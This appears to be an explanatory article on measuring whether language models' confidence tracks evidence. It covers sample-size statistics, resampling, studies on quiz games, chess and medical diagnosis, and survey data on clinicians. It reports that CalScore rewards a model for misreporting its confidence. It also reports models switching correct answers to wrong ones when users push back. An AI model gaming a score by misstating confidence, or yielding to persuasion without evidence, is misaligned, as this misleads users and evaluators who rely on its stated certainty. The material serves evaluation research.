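A system that gives every patient a 10% chance of disease passes all three tests. Its probability without a medical test result equals the average of its probabilities with each possible result, since all of them are 10%. Its probabilities never change, so there is no change to predict, and its movement and fall in uncertainty are both zero. The system is calibrated but useless for telling patients apart if 10% of them have the disease, and it is wrong if 40% do.

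Adding or reversing a decisive fact would expose this system, and doing so requires some medical knowledge but not the patient's diagnosis. Subtler errors can still go undetected, such as a consistent set of probabilities based on a wrong estimate of the test's accuracy.

Greater consistency doesn't guarantee better answers either. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared the consistency of several 2024 models with their Brier scores. For the total-probability check, the correlation ranged from −0.11 to 0.77, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. In the same paper, adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to agree with each other made them more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. Kim and colleagues also had mixed results. On one set of commonsense questions, starting with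 five independent answers reduced drift and raised Llama's success rate from 50% to 78%, but its calibration error rose from 0.127 to 0.197.

The tests are most useful when the true answer will be known late or never. They can include the tired patients whose doctors never find a cause. For the same reason, Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028.

Consistency tests can also help a tester choose which patients an expert panel should review. The panel could start with those for whom the system's direct answer and weighted average differ most, since at least one of those figures must be wrong. It should also review a random sample of the others, because the system's answers for them may be consistent but wrong.

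## How many ladders does a reliable result need?

The hypothetical systems A and B answered questions about thousands of cases, so chance hardly affected their scores. Real tests are much smaller. Li and colleagues tested confidence on 60 emergency patients, 63 exam cases and 80 linked-paragraph questions, and Meyer and colleagues used 99 trivia questions. With so few cases, a system can look overconfident on a rung through bad luck alone.

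As a rough guide, a tester needs about 200 ladders to detect a 10-point gap between confidence and success rate on one rung, and about 800 to detect a 5-point gap.

### Detecting a gap on one rung

Suppose a system reports 60% confidence on a rung where its true success rate is 50%. The tester accepts a 5% chance of announcing a gap when none exists (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one (80% power). The number of ladders is then

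n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s(1 − s) / g²,

where s is the success rate and g is the gap. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. In this case, n = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula of the same form for comparing two models.

The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an average. With 196 ladders, the success rate has a standard error of √(0.25/196), or 3.6 points. A measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 7 points. The true gap of 10 points is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, so the measured gap exceeds it in 80% of tests.

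| True gap | Ladders at 50% success | Ladders at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 196 | 71 |
| 5 points | 784 | 282 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 1,764 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of ladders needed. The figures assume the system reports the same confidence for every case on the rung. If its confidence is higher on the cases it gets right, fewer ladders are needed.

A test with too few ladders can also overestimate the gaps it detects. With 50 ladders, a measured gap has to reach 14 points to be significant. The tester would detect a true 10-point gap only 29% of the time, and would overestimate it by at least 4 points each of those times.

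### More ladders or more answers?

A tester with few cases can reduce noise by asking about each one several times, but only up to a point. Miller divides the noise in a test into differences in difficulty between cases and variation in the model's answers to the same case. Repetition reduces only the second.

If the success rates for the cases on a rung are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the variance of 0.25 in the formula is made up of 1/12 from differences between cases and 1/6 from variation between answers to the same case. Averaging K answers per case reduces the second part to 1/(6K).

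| Answers per case | Ladders to detect a 10-point gap | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 196 |
| 2 | 131 | 262 |
| 10 | 79 | 790 |
| Unlimited | 66 | Unlimited |

Asking the system about each case several times is worthwhile if experts have to write the cases by hand, since getting another answer takes much less work than writing another case. Repetition adds no information if the system always gives the same answer.

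The best balance between adding questions and repeating them depends on the questions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, describes two sets of problems on which models scored about 83% on average. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On logic problems, the answers to each question varied more and the questions differed less in difficulty. Repeating questions would therefore help more with the logic problems, and adding questions would help more with the table problems.

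Testers sometimes try to remove the variation by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Miller advises against this. If each answer is a single word, "true" or "false", a temperature of zero makes the model give its more likely answer every time. In the example above, every case would then have a success rate of 0% or 100%. The variance between cases would triple to 1/4, so the tester would need 196 ladders again, and repetition could no longer reduce that number.

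### The noise in ten answers

When Li and colleagues estimate a success rate from ten answers, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/10), where s is the true rate. This is 16 percentage points when s is 50% and 9 when it is 90%. The difference between two such estimates can have a standard error of 22 points, so a fall from six correct answers to four on a single ladder is little evidence that the true rate fell.

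This noise makes it hard to tell whether confidence follows success. For example, most of the changes in Kimi K2.6's success rate on emergency admissions were at most one answer in ten.

The noise also adds s(1 − s)/10 to the expected squared error, even for a system that reports its exact success rate. This is 0.025 at a success rate of 50%. It averages 0.019 across the four rungs that Systems A and B faced, so B scored 0.038 by this method when its true excess was 0.019.

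In the real datasets, Li and colleagues estimated the addition at 0.003 to 0.008, against average scores of 0.092 to 0.111 for the models they had trained. It was small because the models tended to get an evidence state right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. A tester can remove it by calculating s(1 − s)/9 from each estimated success rate and subtracting the average. (Dividing by 9 instead of 10 corrects for using an estimate in place of the true rate.)

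### Rungs of one ladder are not independent

A patient with an unusual disease is likely to be difficult on every rung, so four answers about her tell the tester less than answers about four different patients. *GYROval* describes how survey researchers adjust for this kind of overlap. They divide the number of answers by the *design effect*,

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of rungs and ρ is the correlation between errors on two rungs of the same ladder. With four rungs and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9. One hundred ladders give 400 answers, but the average over all of them is only as precise as an average of 400/1.9, or about 211, independent answers.

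Ignoring the overlap can make a result look far more precise than it is. In one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 after he accounted for the overlap.

The same overlap is an advantage when the tester compares two rungs. Suppose the tester wants to detect a 10-point difference between the gaps on two rungs, each with a success rate near 50%. With different patients on each rung, the variances add up to 0.5, and the test needs 392 patients per rung, or 784 in all. If both rungs use the same patients, the variance of the difference is

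0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.35,

and 275 ladders are enough. A difficult patient lowers success on both rungs, so much of the effect disappears from the difference.

Comparing two systems on the same ladders has the same benefit. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for a programming test with 164 questions. A difference between two models has to be about 11 points to be significant if the analysis doesn't account for both models answering the same questions. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

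### Resampling whole ladders

A simple way to calculate errors for any measure is the *bootstrap*, which imitates running the test again with other cases. For a test with 200 ladders, the tester:

1. draws 200 ladders at random from the test, allowing the same ladder to come up more than once, and keeps all the rungs and repeated answers of each ladder together
2. calculates the measure from the ladders drawn
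3. does this 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the 95% interval.

Drawing individual answers instead would break up the ladders and treat the rungs as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise draws each question together with all its rewordings. If the same chance events affect several ladders, as with houses on the same river, the tester should draw all of that river's ladders as one group. According to *GYROval* (2026), a test needs about 50 independent groups, because the usual formulas understate the error when there are fewer.

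Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, since a formula can account for the grouping. The bootstrap is more useful for complicated measures such as the change correlation.

Meyer and colleagues used 2,000 draws of their trivia questions to test whether combining stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers improved on stated confidence alone. For DeepSeek Flash, the combination lowered the Brier score from 0.042 to 0.040. But the 95% interval for the change ran from an improvement of 0.021 to a worsening of 0.016, so the test does not show that combining the two measures helps.

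Readers should check what a published margin of error covers. Li and colleagues report Kimi's change correlation on emergency admissions, before training, as 0.320 ± 0.000. The margin covers three repeated runs on the same 60 patients, which all gave the same result, but not the choice of patients. For comparison, a correlation of 0.32 from 60 independent pairs has a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.53.

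### Small groups exaggerate calibration error

Expected calibration error has another problem in small tests. It counts each group's gap as positive whether the system was overconfident or underconfident, so chance errors in opposite directions do not cancel.

Suppose a system reports 50% confidence for each of 20 answers, and its true success rate is 50%. It will get exactly ten right only 18% of the time. On average, the share it gets right will differ from 50% by about 9 points, even though the system is perfectly calibrated.

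| Answers in the group | Average gap from chance alone, at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12 points |
| 20 | 9 points |
| 100 | 4 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points |

The bias is smaller at high success rates, about 5 points for 20 answers at 90%. InfoECE has the same bias, because it also averages absolute gaps.

Small tests can also favour a system that ignores the evidence. System A puts all its answers in one group, while the honest system spreads them over four. Both have a true calibration error of zero, but if the rungs were independent, a test with 20 ladders would show an average error of about 4 points for A and about 7.5 for the honest system.

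Meyer and colleagues divided their 99 answers into ten groups and found calibration errors of 2.9 points for DeepSeek and 4.8 for Claude Sonnet 5. Changing one of the 99 answers from right to wrong can move the error by about a point, so two answers could account for the whole difference between the models.

The tester can estimate how much calibration error to expect from chance by simulating the results, marking each answer right at random with the probability the system gave it. The average error over 1,000 such simulations is what a perfectly calibrated system would get. If the real system's error is not clearly higher, the test has not shown that it is miscalibrated. The signed gap on each rung does not have this bias, which is another reason to report it.

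### Wording, settings and model updates

More ladders do not reduce errors that affect every ladder in the same way, most obviously those caused by the wording of the question. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek for its confidence in a separate message instead of with the answer, its calibration error rose from 2.9 to 13.3 points. Rewording the separate request changed the two models' stated probabilities by another 4 to 8 points on average, without changing the answers.

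Suppose switching between reasonable wordings typically moves a system's average confidence by 5 points (an invented figure). A test with one wording then has an error of about 5 points from the choice of wording, whether it uses 200 ladders or 20,000. Averaging over five wordings reduces this error to 5/√5, or about 2.2 points. Using the same wordings on every rung keeps a change of wording from being mistaken for an effect of missing information.

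NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network for AI measurement, recommends using one set of questions to choose prompts and settings and another to report results. Otherwise, the tester may pick the wording that happened to work best on the test questions.

NAAIMES also warns that the service running the model can affect results. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. The same model may have different capabilities depending on the provider, and a faulty configuration can make it worse without any obvious sign. The guidance suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences.

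Providers also update their models. Meyer and colleagues limit their conclusions to the model versions and dates they tested. If a tester runs all the top rungs in one week and all the bottom rungs in the next, they could mistake the effect of an update in between for an effect of the change in evidence. Running the rungs in random order over a short period prevents this.

A good check on the whole procedure is to compare two runs of the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. The true difference is zero, so if the analysis often shows a significant difference, its standard errors must be too small. The same paper cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. At that rate, a reported standard error of 3 points should be 5 to 7.5 points.

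### Testing many models and rungs

Five models on four rungs give 20 gaps to test. If all five models were perfectly calibrated and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by 20. Detecting a 10-point gap then takes about 370 ladders instead of 196. *Holm's method* is less strict. It sorts the results from strongest to weakest, compares the strongest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the reported findings. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can apply either method to every comparison, including those a tester might prefer to leave out.

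Planning fewer tests is often better. A tester could run one test per model, such as whether its overconfidence is greater on the bottom rung than on the top, which reduces 20 tests to five. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) takes a similar approach. It corrects for multiple comparisons across a stated set of main tests and labels the others exploratory.

### A minimum reporting list

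Many published tests omit even basic information about uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers include any statistics. Guidance on what to publish is recent: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a first draft until March 2026, and NAAIMES published its guidance in July. For a ladder, a report should include at least:

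- **The plan:** the main measure, the smallest gap worth detecting, the number of ladders that this requires and the number of comparisons, all fixed before the test.
- **The cases:** where they came from, how the tester selected them, and the number of ladders, rungs and answers per rung.
- **The system:** the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the test.
- **The settings:** every prompt in full, the temperature, the amount of reasoning allowed and whether any safeguards were on, since these can cause refusals.
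- **The marking:** who or what marked the answers, and how often a human check of a random sample agreed.
- **The results:** confidence, success rate and share of refusals on each rung, with 95% intervals from resampling whole ladders.
- **The chance level:** the calibration error that a perfectly calibrated system would show in a test of the same size.
- **The variation:** how much the main result changed between wordings and between repeated runs.
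- **The raw data:** every answer and stated probability, labelled by ladder and rung, so that others can recalculate the errors.

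## What have tests on trivia and guessing games found?

Trivia and guessing games suit ladders well because every question has a known answer and the clues can arrive one at a time. In most of these tests, language models were far too confident when they had few clues. How overconfident they appeared depended a lot on how the researchers measured confidence. Many of the models tested are now old.

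### Quiz players against models

Sung and colleagues used their GRACE quiz questions to compare models with people. At three live competitions, three models and 17 teams of experienced players played 93 matches, 55 of them between people and a model. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, a small open model. A side that buzzed to interrupt the clues earned ten points for a correct answer and lost five for a wrong one, so buzzing early made sense only with good reason to be confident. The competitions produced 1,749 data points on when each side buzzed and whether it was right.

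The researchers worked out each model's buzzes beforehand, placing each one at the first clue where the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer passed a threshold.

People were generally less accurate than the models but better calibrated. When players and models had to guess after each clue, the weaker three-quarters of the players were right less often than the top models for most of a question. But teams at that level usually had a better balance of correct and incorrect buzzes. The best quarter of the teams did better than the models on both accuracy and the balance of buzzes, and their rate of correct buzzes peaked at more than twice that of the best model.

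The models were also too hesitant when they were right. In a separate survey of fifteen players, those who had the right answer were willing to buzz more than half the time on most questions, compared with less than 45% for the models. As more clues appeared, players with the right answer became more willing to buzz, but the models became less willing.

There are two reasons to be careful with this comparison. First, the models' thresholds came from ordinary quiz questions, whereas the GRACE questions were written to mislead a model. Players could become more cautious when they noticed this, but the models' thresholds were fixed. Second, on one measure, the ratio of correct to incorrect buzzes, GPT-4o did slightly better than the people in every subject.

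The models did best when a clue contained a name closely tied to the answer, and worst when the clue gave only a description or fitted several plausible answers. One question mentioned a writer's trip to Eatonville to write about the local author Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while human players correctly answered "Alice Walker".

### How CalScore works

Sung and colleagues score each model with *CalScore*, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily when people don't know the answer yet. For each clue, let c be the model's confidence, let g be 1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and let h be the share of human buzzes so far that were correct. Then

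CalScore = 1 − r(average of (1 − h) × g × c),

where r rescales the average to run from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better. Here is an invented question with three clues:

| Clue | h | Model's answer | Confidence | (1 − h) × g × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Wrong | 80% | −0.80 |
| Second | 0.25 | Wrong | 60% | −0.45 |
| Third | 0.50 | Right | 90% | +0.45 |

The average before rescaling is −0.27. It would be −0.17 without the adjustment for human performance, which makes the result worse because the model was wrong while people were still unsure, and right only after many of them knew the answer.

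CalScore is not a proper scoring rule, because a model can raise its expected score by misreporting its confidence. A model with a 70% chance of being right adds an expected 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28 to the average (before the human adjustment) if it reports 70%, but 0.40 if it reports 100%. If its chance of being right is below 50%, it does best to report 0%.

The score also mixes calibration with accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence averages −0.12, while an overconfident model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 100% averages +0.80. CalScore therefore measures how well a model plays the quiz better than it measures calibration. When the models stated their confidence as percentages, GPT-4 had the best CalScore of six models (0.588, against 0.604 for GPT-4o), although GPT-4o had the better Brier score and the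 lower expected calibration error.

### Does confidence keep up with the clues?

Zhang and colleagues used GRACE, the older TrickMe questions, and their own object and city guessing games. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, all open models from 2024, and measured the models' confidence in five ways. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The gaps are InfoECE values, the average difference between confidence and success rate as the clues accumulate, in percentage points.

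| How they obtained confidence | Objects | Cities | GRACE | TrickMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 60 | 66 | 39 | 47 |
| Stated percentage after step-by-step reasoning | 58 | 70 | 96 | 81 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 33 | 57 | 16 | 20 |
| Probability of "true" | 68 | 80 | 37 | 36 |
| Probability of "sufficient" | 13 | 5 | 12 | 23 |
| *Success rate* | *34%* | *19%* | *48%* | *54%* |

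The 96 and the 81 are probably errors. A model that was right 48% of the time and reported 100% confidence in every answer would have a gap of only about 52 points.

Across the four models, the gaps for stated percentages and for the probability of "true" were mostly between 40 and 80 points. In the city game, Llama 3.1 70B was right 19% of the time, so a gap of 80 points means its average probability of "true" was about 99%.

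The exception is the 5-point gap for the sufficiency question (whether the hints leave only one possible answer). The model's confidence generally rose as hints arrived, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82, so the small gap was not simply the result of low probabilities throughout. But the other three models had gaps of 27 to 35 points on the same question in the same game, so the method does not work equally well for every model.

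In the city game, an empty hint raised the probability of "true" by 15 points for Qwen2.5 72B, half as much as a real hint did. For Llama 3.1 8B, an empty hint raised it by 12 points, slightly more than the 10 points that a real hint added.

The sufficiency question had the opposite problem. After an empty hint, Llama 3.1 70B's probability of "sufficient" fell from 14% to 3%. An empty hint is no reason to become less confident, though Zhang and colleagues count the drop in the method's favour because the added length did not raise the probability. Qwen2.5 72B's probability fell by 12 points after an empty hint and by 13 after a real one, so it did not distinguish between them.

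No model's stated percentage rose significantly after an empty hint in the city game. However, stated percentages did not respond reliably to real hints either, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell by 9 points after a real hint.

The researchers also measured each model's confidence in the correct answer, even when the model guessed something else. This usually rose more steadily than the model's confidence in its own guess. When a model switches its guess from Kuala Lumpur to Bogor, its confidence in its guess starts to refer to a different claim, while the probability it gives Bogor refers to the same claim throughout. This is another reason to record event probabilities on a ladder.

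### Persuasion without new evidence

A conversation can also get longer because the user disagrees. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models trivia and science questions, then tried to persuade them to change their answers. They chose the messages at random and sent them after both right and wrong answers, so the messages gave no useful evidence about which answers were wrong.

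*ECE@T* is the expected calibration error at a single turn of the conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B on general trivia, with confidence based on the probability of the words in its answer, the error rose from 6 points on the first turn to 26 on the second. The model changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. Averaged over the three sets of questions, in about 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had just switched away from a correct answer.

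To fix this, the researchers trained a small add-on network called *MTCal*, leaving the language model itself unchanged. They grouped the model's answers by turn and confidence, calculated each group's success rate, and trained the network to predict that rate from the model's internal state. On the trivia questions, Llama's second-turn error fell from 26 points to 2. A network trained on one set of questions worked nearly as well on the other two.

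The Brier score improved much less, from 0.222 to 0.200. On the science questions, Gemma 2 9B's stated percentages had a better Brier score than the trained network's (0.107 against 0.122), even though their calibration error was far higher (16 points against 4). The network was probably better at matching average success rates than at telling right answers from wrong ones, because it was trained to predict group averages.

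The same team built *ConfChat*, which uses the network's confidence to choose the words of each reply and gives extra weight to the model's first answer. ConfChat kept accuracy fairly stable under persuasion. On a ladder, however, later turns bring real evidence that should sometimes overturn the first answer, and these experiments did not test whether ConfChat lets the model change its answer in those cases.

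### Counting bird species

A small test of newer models used ranges instead of confidence in a single answer. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026) asked six models how many species belong to particular bird groups at three nested levels (genus, family and order). In a separate session for each group, the model gave a low, a middle and a high estimate, which together describe an 80% range.

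A genus cannot contain more species than its family, so a tester can spot contradictory answers without knowing the true numbers. Only two such contradictions occurred, both with Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also made the subtler mistake of treating a genus and its family as the same size.

GPT-4o had the lowest expected calibration error of the six models, but only because its nearly constant confidence happened to match its nearly constant accuracy. The hypothetical System A got a perfect score for the same reason.

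A question about a narrower taxonomic group can be easier, so the levels don't quite form a question ladder. A model might know exactly how many species are in a small genus but only roughly how many are in a whole order. It is more useful to compare groups that taxonomists agree on with groups they are still revising, for which a good model should give wider ranges. A companion post, *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much better calibrated than the other models on the settled groups. Claude Opus 4.8 did better on disputed ones such as *Accipiter*, a genus of hawks.

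With only 54 questions per model, these differences could easily be due to chance. The author estimates that distinguishing Sonnet 5 from Opus would take more than 3,000 questions. An earlier round of the project tested whether ranges widen as questions become more specific. That test is closer to a general-to-individual ladder, but neither post gives its results.

### Finding a hidden chess piece

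In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) tested models on a chess variant in which they had almost no useful information. A player wins by capturing the opponent's secret royal piece, and each player can secretly transfer royal status to another piece during the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which opposing piece was royal. The game's log then showed whether the model was right.

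The table shows how often a captured piece was royal when the model had given it a probability of at least 50%.

| Model | Correct captures | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 2% | 0% to 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14% | 4% to 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, shorter token limit | 7 of 24 | 29% | 15% to 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer token limit | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
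| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50% | 22% to 79% |

Flash-Lite's result was similar in two separate batches of games (0 of 22 and 1 of 40). The samples for the other models are too small to rank most of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight captures do not show that it was overconfident.

The hidden piece was also nearly impossible to find. Once the rules no longer determined which piece was royal, no method that Joshi tried reliably beat giving every piece the same probability, which is about 8% each with 12 pieces left. Even a purpose-built program with full access to the game's internal state did not reliably do better. Flash-Lite's mistake was therefore to report 50% or more when it had little basis for any guess, rather than to miss the piece. This is like the bottom rung of a ladder, where the right answer is close to the base rate.

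Captures are an unusual sample, because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the royal one. But Flash-Lite also had a worse Brier score than assigning equal probabilities would have when Joshi included every turn after the opening.

Flash-Lite may simply be overconfident about everything. Joshi notes that it was the worst calibrated of 15 models in another test, ConfidenceBench, but argues that a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere, whereas about 99% of Flash-Lite's excess error at captures came from the high-confidence ones. That figure is weak evidence against general overconfidence, because a wrong answer adds 0.64 to the squared error at 80% confidence and only 0.01 at 10%, so a few confident mistakes would dominate the total for almost any overconfident model.

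According to Joshi, five of the 15 models in ConfidenceBench, from three companies, also had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline. So overconfidence is still common among newer models, although the test did not vary the amount of information.

A second test with hidden information used poker and an older model. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B during two-player games. These beliefs were slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the cards and the opponent's actions implied together, which suggests the model gave too little weight to the opponent's play.

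### Where the studies agree and differ

The clearest common finding is that models are overconfident when they have little information. GPT-4 buzzed too early, the 2024 models stated high percentages after a few hints about a city, and Flash-Lite was confident about a piece it had almost no way of finding. These tasks probably make models look more overconfident than ordinary questions would, because they are hard by design and overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty.

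In most of the hint games and quizzes that Zhang and colleagues ran, the models' confidence tended to rise as clues arrived, but it started far too high. This is closer to System B, which responds to evidence but is overconfident, than to System A, which always reports the same confidence.

Much of the disagreement about the size of the error comes from how researchers measure confidence. Sung and colleagues tested the same models on the same questions using both stated percentages and token probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 69 points with stated percentages and 40 with token probabilities, while GPT-4 had a lower error with stated percentages (26 against 39). *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports that models' internal representations of a hidden game state are substantially more accurate than their stated descriptions of it. A high stated percentage can therefore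 result from poor reporting as well as from a poor estimate.

The best method also depends on the type of question. Agreement among repeated answers worked fairly well for Llama 3.1 70B on the quizzes, with gaps of 16 and 20 points, but badly on cities, with a gap of 57. This is probably because a model that doesn't know a quiz answer gives varied guesses, while a model with a few hints about a city keeps naming the same famous one.

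Comparisons with people depend on the setting too. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that asked people and four models how well they expected to do at tasks such as trivia and predicting football results. Both groups tended to be overconfident, but only the people adjusted their confidence after doing badly, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*. The people in GRACE did better, but they were experienced quiz players who lost points for buzzing too soon.

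## What have tests on medical diagnosis found?

Clinicians often overestimate how likely a disease is, and language models make some of the same mistakes. Most medical tests of models vary the information or record confidence, but not both, so they cover only part of what a ladder measures. One recent study does both and suggests that training can correct much of the error.

### Clinicians and GPT-4 on the same patients

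*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 practitioners in US primary care, about half of them doctors still in training. For each of four patients, they estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians used published studies to set reference ranges for these probabilities. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) later gave the same cases to GPT-4, running each one 100 times.

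The patients were a 35-year-old smoker with a fever and a productive cough, a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms at a yearly check-up, a 43-year-old woman with unusual chest pain but a normal heart tracing, and a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain. The table gives the median estimates.

| Disease and test | Stage | Reference | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | Before | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
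| | Positive | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| | Negative | 10–19% | 50% | 25% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | Before | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| | Positive | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| | Negative | Under 0.05% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise stress test | Before | 1–4.4% | 10% | 3% |
| | Positive | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| | Negative | 0.4–2.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | Before | 0–1% | 20% | 26% |
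| | Positive | 0–8.3% | 80% | 90% |
| | Negative | 0–0.11% | 5% | 5% |

The clinicians' median estimate was above the reference range every time. These errors matter for treatment because 72.5% of the practitioners would have given the smoker antibiotics even after a negative X-ray.

A fifth question required only arithmetic. It asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people, if the test has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The median answer was 95%, but the right answer is 2%, because for each ill person who tests positive, about 50 healthy people do too.

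### Where the estimates go wrong

An estimate of the probability of disease after a test can be wrong because the starting estimate was wrong or because the test result changed it too much. Morgan and colleagues separated these two errors using the *likelihood ratio*, the number by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease. (The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability.) They calculated the ratio implied by each practitioner's answers and compared it with published figures.

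For pneumonia, most of the error in the final estimates came from starting with too high a probability. The typical practitioner treated a positive X-ray as multiplying the odds by 4.8, when the right figure is 2.6. But someone who started at 80% and used the right figure would still have reached 91%, far above the reference range.

For the stress test, most of the clinicians' error came from how they interpreted the result. They treated a positive result as multiplying the odds of disease by 21, but the figure in published studies is between 2.0 and 2.7. They raised their estimate from 10% to 70%, when a correct update would have raised it to 23% at most.

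The mammogram answers break the averaging rule. After a negative result, at least half of the practitioners left the probability of cancer unchanged or raised it. A positive result can't then also raise the probability, unless positive results never happen.

In every case, GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians', both before testing and after a negative result. This was partly because its answers varied less. For the man with foul-smelling urine, GPT-4's median estimate before testing was further from the truth than the clinicians' (26% against 20%), but its average error was smaller (26 points against 32). Neither GPT-4 nor the clinicians did well on this patient. Some of the clinicians recognised that bacteria in the urine are not an infection if the patient has no symptoms, but GPT-4 did not.

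The stress test shows that a model can start from a reasonable base rate and still misuse the evidence. GPT-4's median estimate was a reasonable 3% before the test, and it rose to 69% after a positive result, when a correct update would have given 6% to 8%. It also rose after a negative result, to 5%, which is inconsistent because a test's positive and negative results cannot both raise the probability.

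GPT-4 is now an old model. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did about as well as GPT-4 on the same cases, except that its stress-test estimates were closer to the reference range. Anyone repeating the survey with a current model should use new patient cases, because the existing ones and their reference ranges have been public for years.

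### How far should one new fact move a diagnosis?

Medical schools use the *script concordance test* to assess the skill that failed in the stress-test case. A student reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, learns one new fact, and rates how much the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, often on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Because there is no single right answer, the score depends on how many members of an expert panel gave the same rating.

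Suppose nine of 15 experts rate a negative strep test −1 and the other six rate it −2. Under the usual scoring method, a student who answers −1 gets a full point, one who answers −2 gets 6/9 of a point, and any other rating earns nothing.

In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues gave language models 750 of these questions from ten datasets. According to PCMedProject's summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the models scored below senior residents and attending physicians. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that even reasoning models did much worse on the questions than on multiple-choice exams. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. Akke and colleagues found similar over-reaction in the biochemical problems, and GPT-4's jump from 3% to 69% is an extreme example.

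Large changes in confidence can be justified. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which imitates oral exams, models whose confidence changed more as information arrived also tended to improve more in accuracy. A decisive biopsy result should change a model's confidence a lot, and a large change is a mistake only when the new information justifies a small one.

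There are several objections to using an expert panel as the standard:

- **Experts disagree.** *ER-Reason* (2025) built similar questions from real emergency notes, and pairs of physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. They agreed much better on the general ordering, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the final diagnosis. Awarding partial credit allows for some disagreement, but it makes small differences between two models' scores hard to interpret.
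- **Experts can share a mistake.** Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, note that the method infers good use of information from agreement with the panel. If a panel read stress tests as Morgan and colleagues' practitioners did, it would award full marks for an over-reaction and penalise a model that updated correctly.
- **Avoiding extremes can pay.** If panellists seldom choose −2 or +2, a model could raise its score by changing each of these ratings to −1 or +1, without getting any better at judging which facts matter.
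- **A rating is not a probability.** In the earlier worked examples, a negative test moved one patient from 40% to 13% and another from 10% to 2.4%. Both results multiplied the odds by the same amount, but one is a fall of 27 points and the other a fall of 8. The scale does not specify whether they deserve the same rating.

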